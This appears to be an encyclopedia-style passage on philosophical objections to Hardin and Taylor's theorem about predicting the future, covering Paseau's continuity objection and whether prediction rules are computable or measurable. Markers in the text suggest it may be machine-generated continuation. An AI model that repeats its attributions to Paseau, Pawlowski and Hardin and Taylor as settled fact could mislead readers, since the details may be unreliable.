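In 2011 Paseau added an objection he considers unanswerable. The guarantee requires future time to be continuous, and someone who doubts that the past is a guide to the future has no reason to believe that time will be continuous. If the rest of time consisted of a million separate instants, the rule could be wrong at all of them. Paseau thinks the theorem does solve a weaker version of Hume's problem for someone who accepts that time is continuous and accepts axioms that define the ordering.

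Even then, its practical value would be slight. After any moment there is an interval in which the rule makes no errors, but nobody can know how long that interval will last, and there may be no minimum length. In Paseau's example, someone wants to sleep because the rule predicts that no predator will attack, but the prediction may fail before they wake. Hardin and Taylor themselves wrote that their results "do not give a practical means of predicting the future".

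### The price of a computable method

This success was never available to an agent with a finite history, so the agent loses none of it by insisting on computable methods. Every rule for finite histories has opposing sequences, whether or not a program can carry out the rule. Pawlowski (2017), in *Philosophical Aspects of an Alleged Connection Between the Axiom of Choice and Predicting the Future*, therefore sees no point in asking whether Hardin and Taylor's rule is computable when time comes in steps, since the rule has no guarantee of success in that case.

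If an observer could take in a continuous past, it would matter a great deal whether its methods were restricted. Without a restriction, some rule succeeds at almost every moment in every possible world, and no measurable rule can match it. But requiring a measurable rule is much less demanding than requiring a computable one. An agent limited to measurable rules could still look up the halting lamp's answers, for example, so the trouble with Hardin and Taylor's rule is not a reason to require computability.
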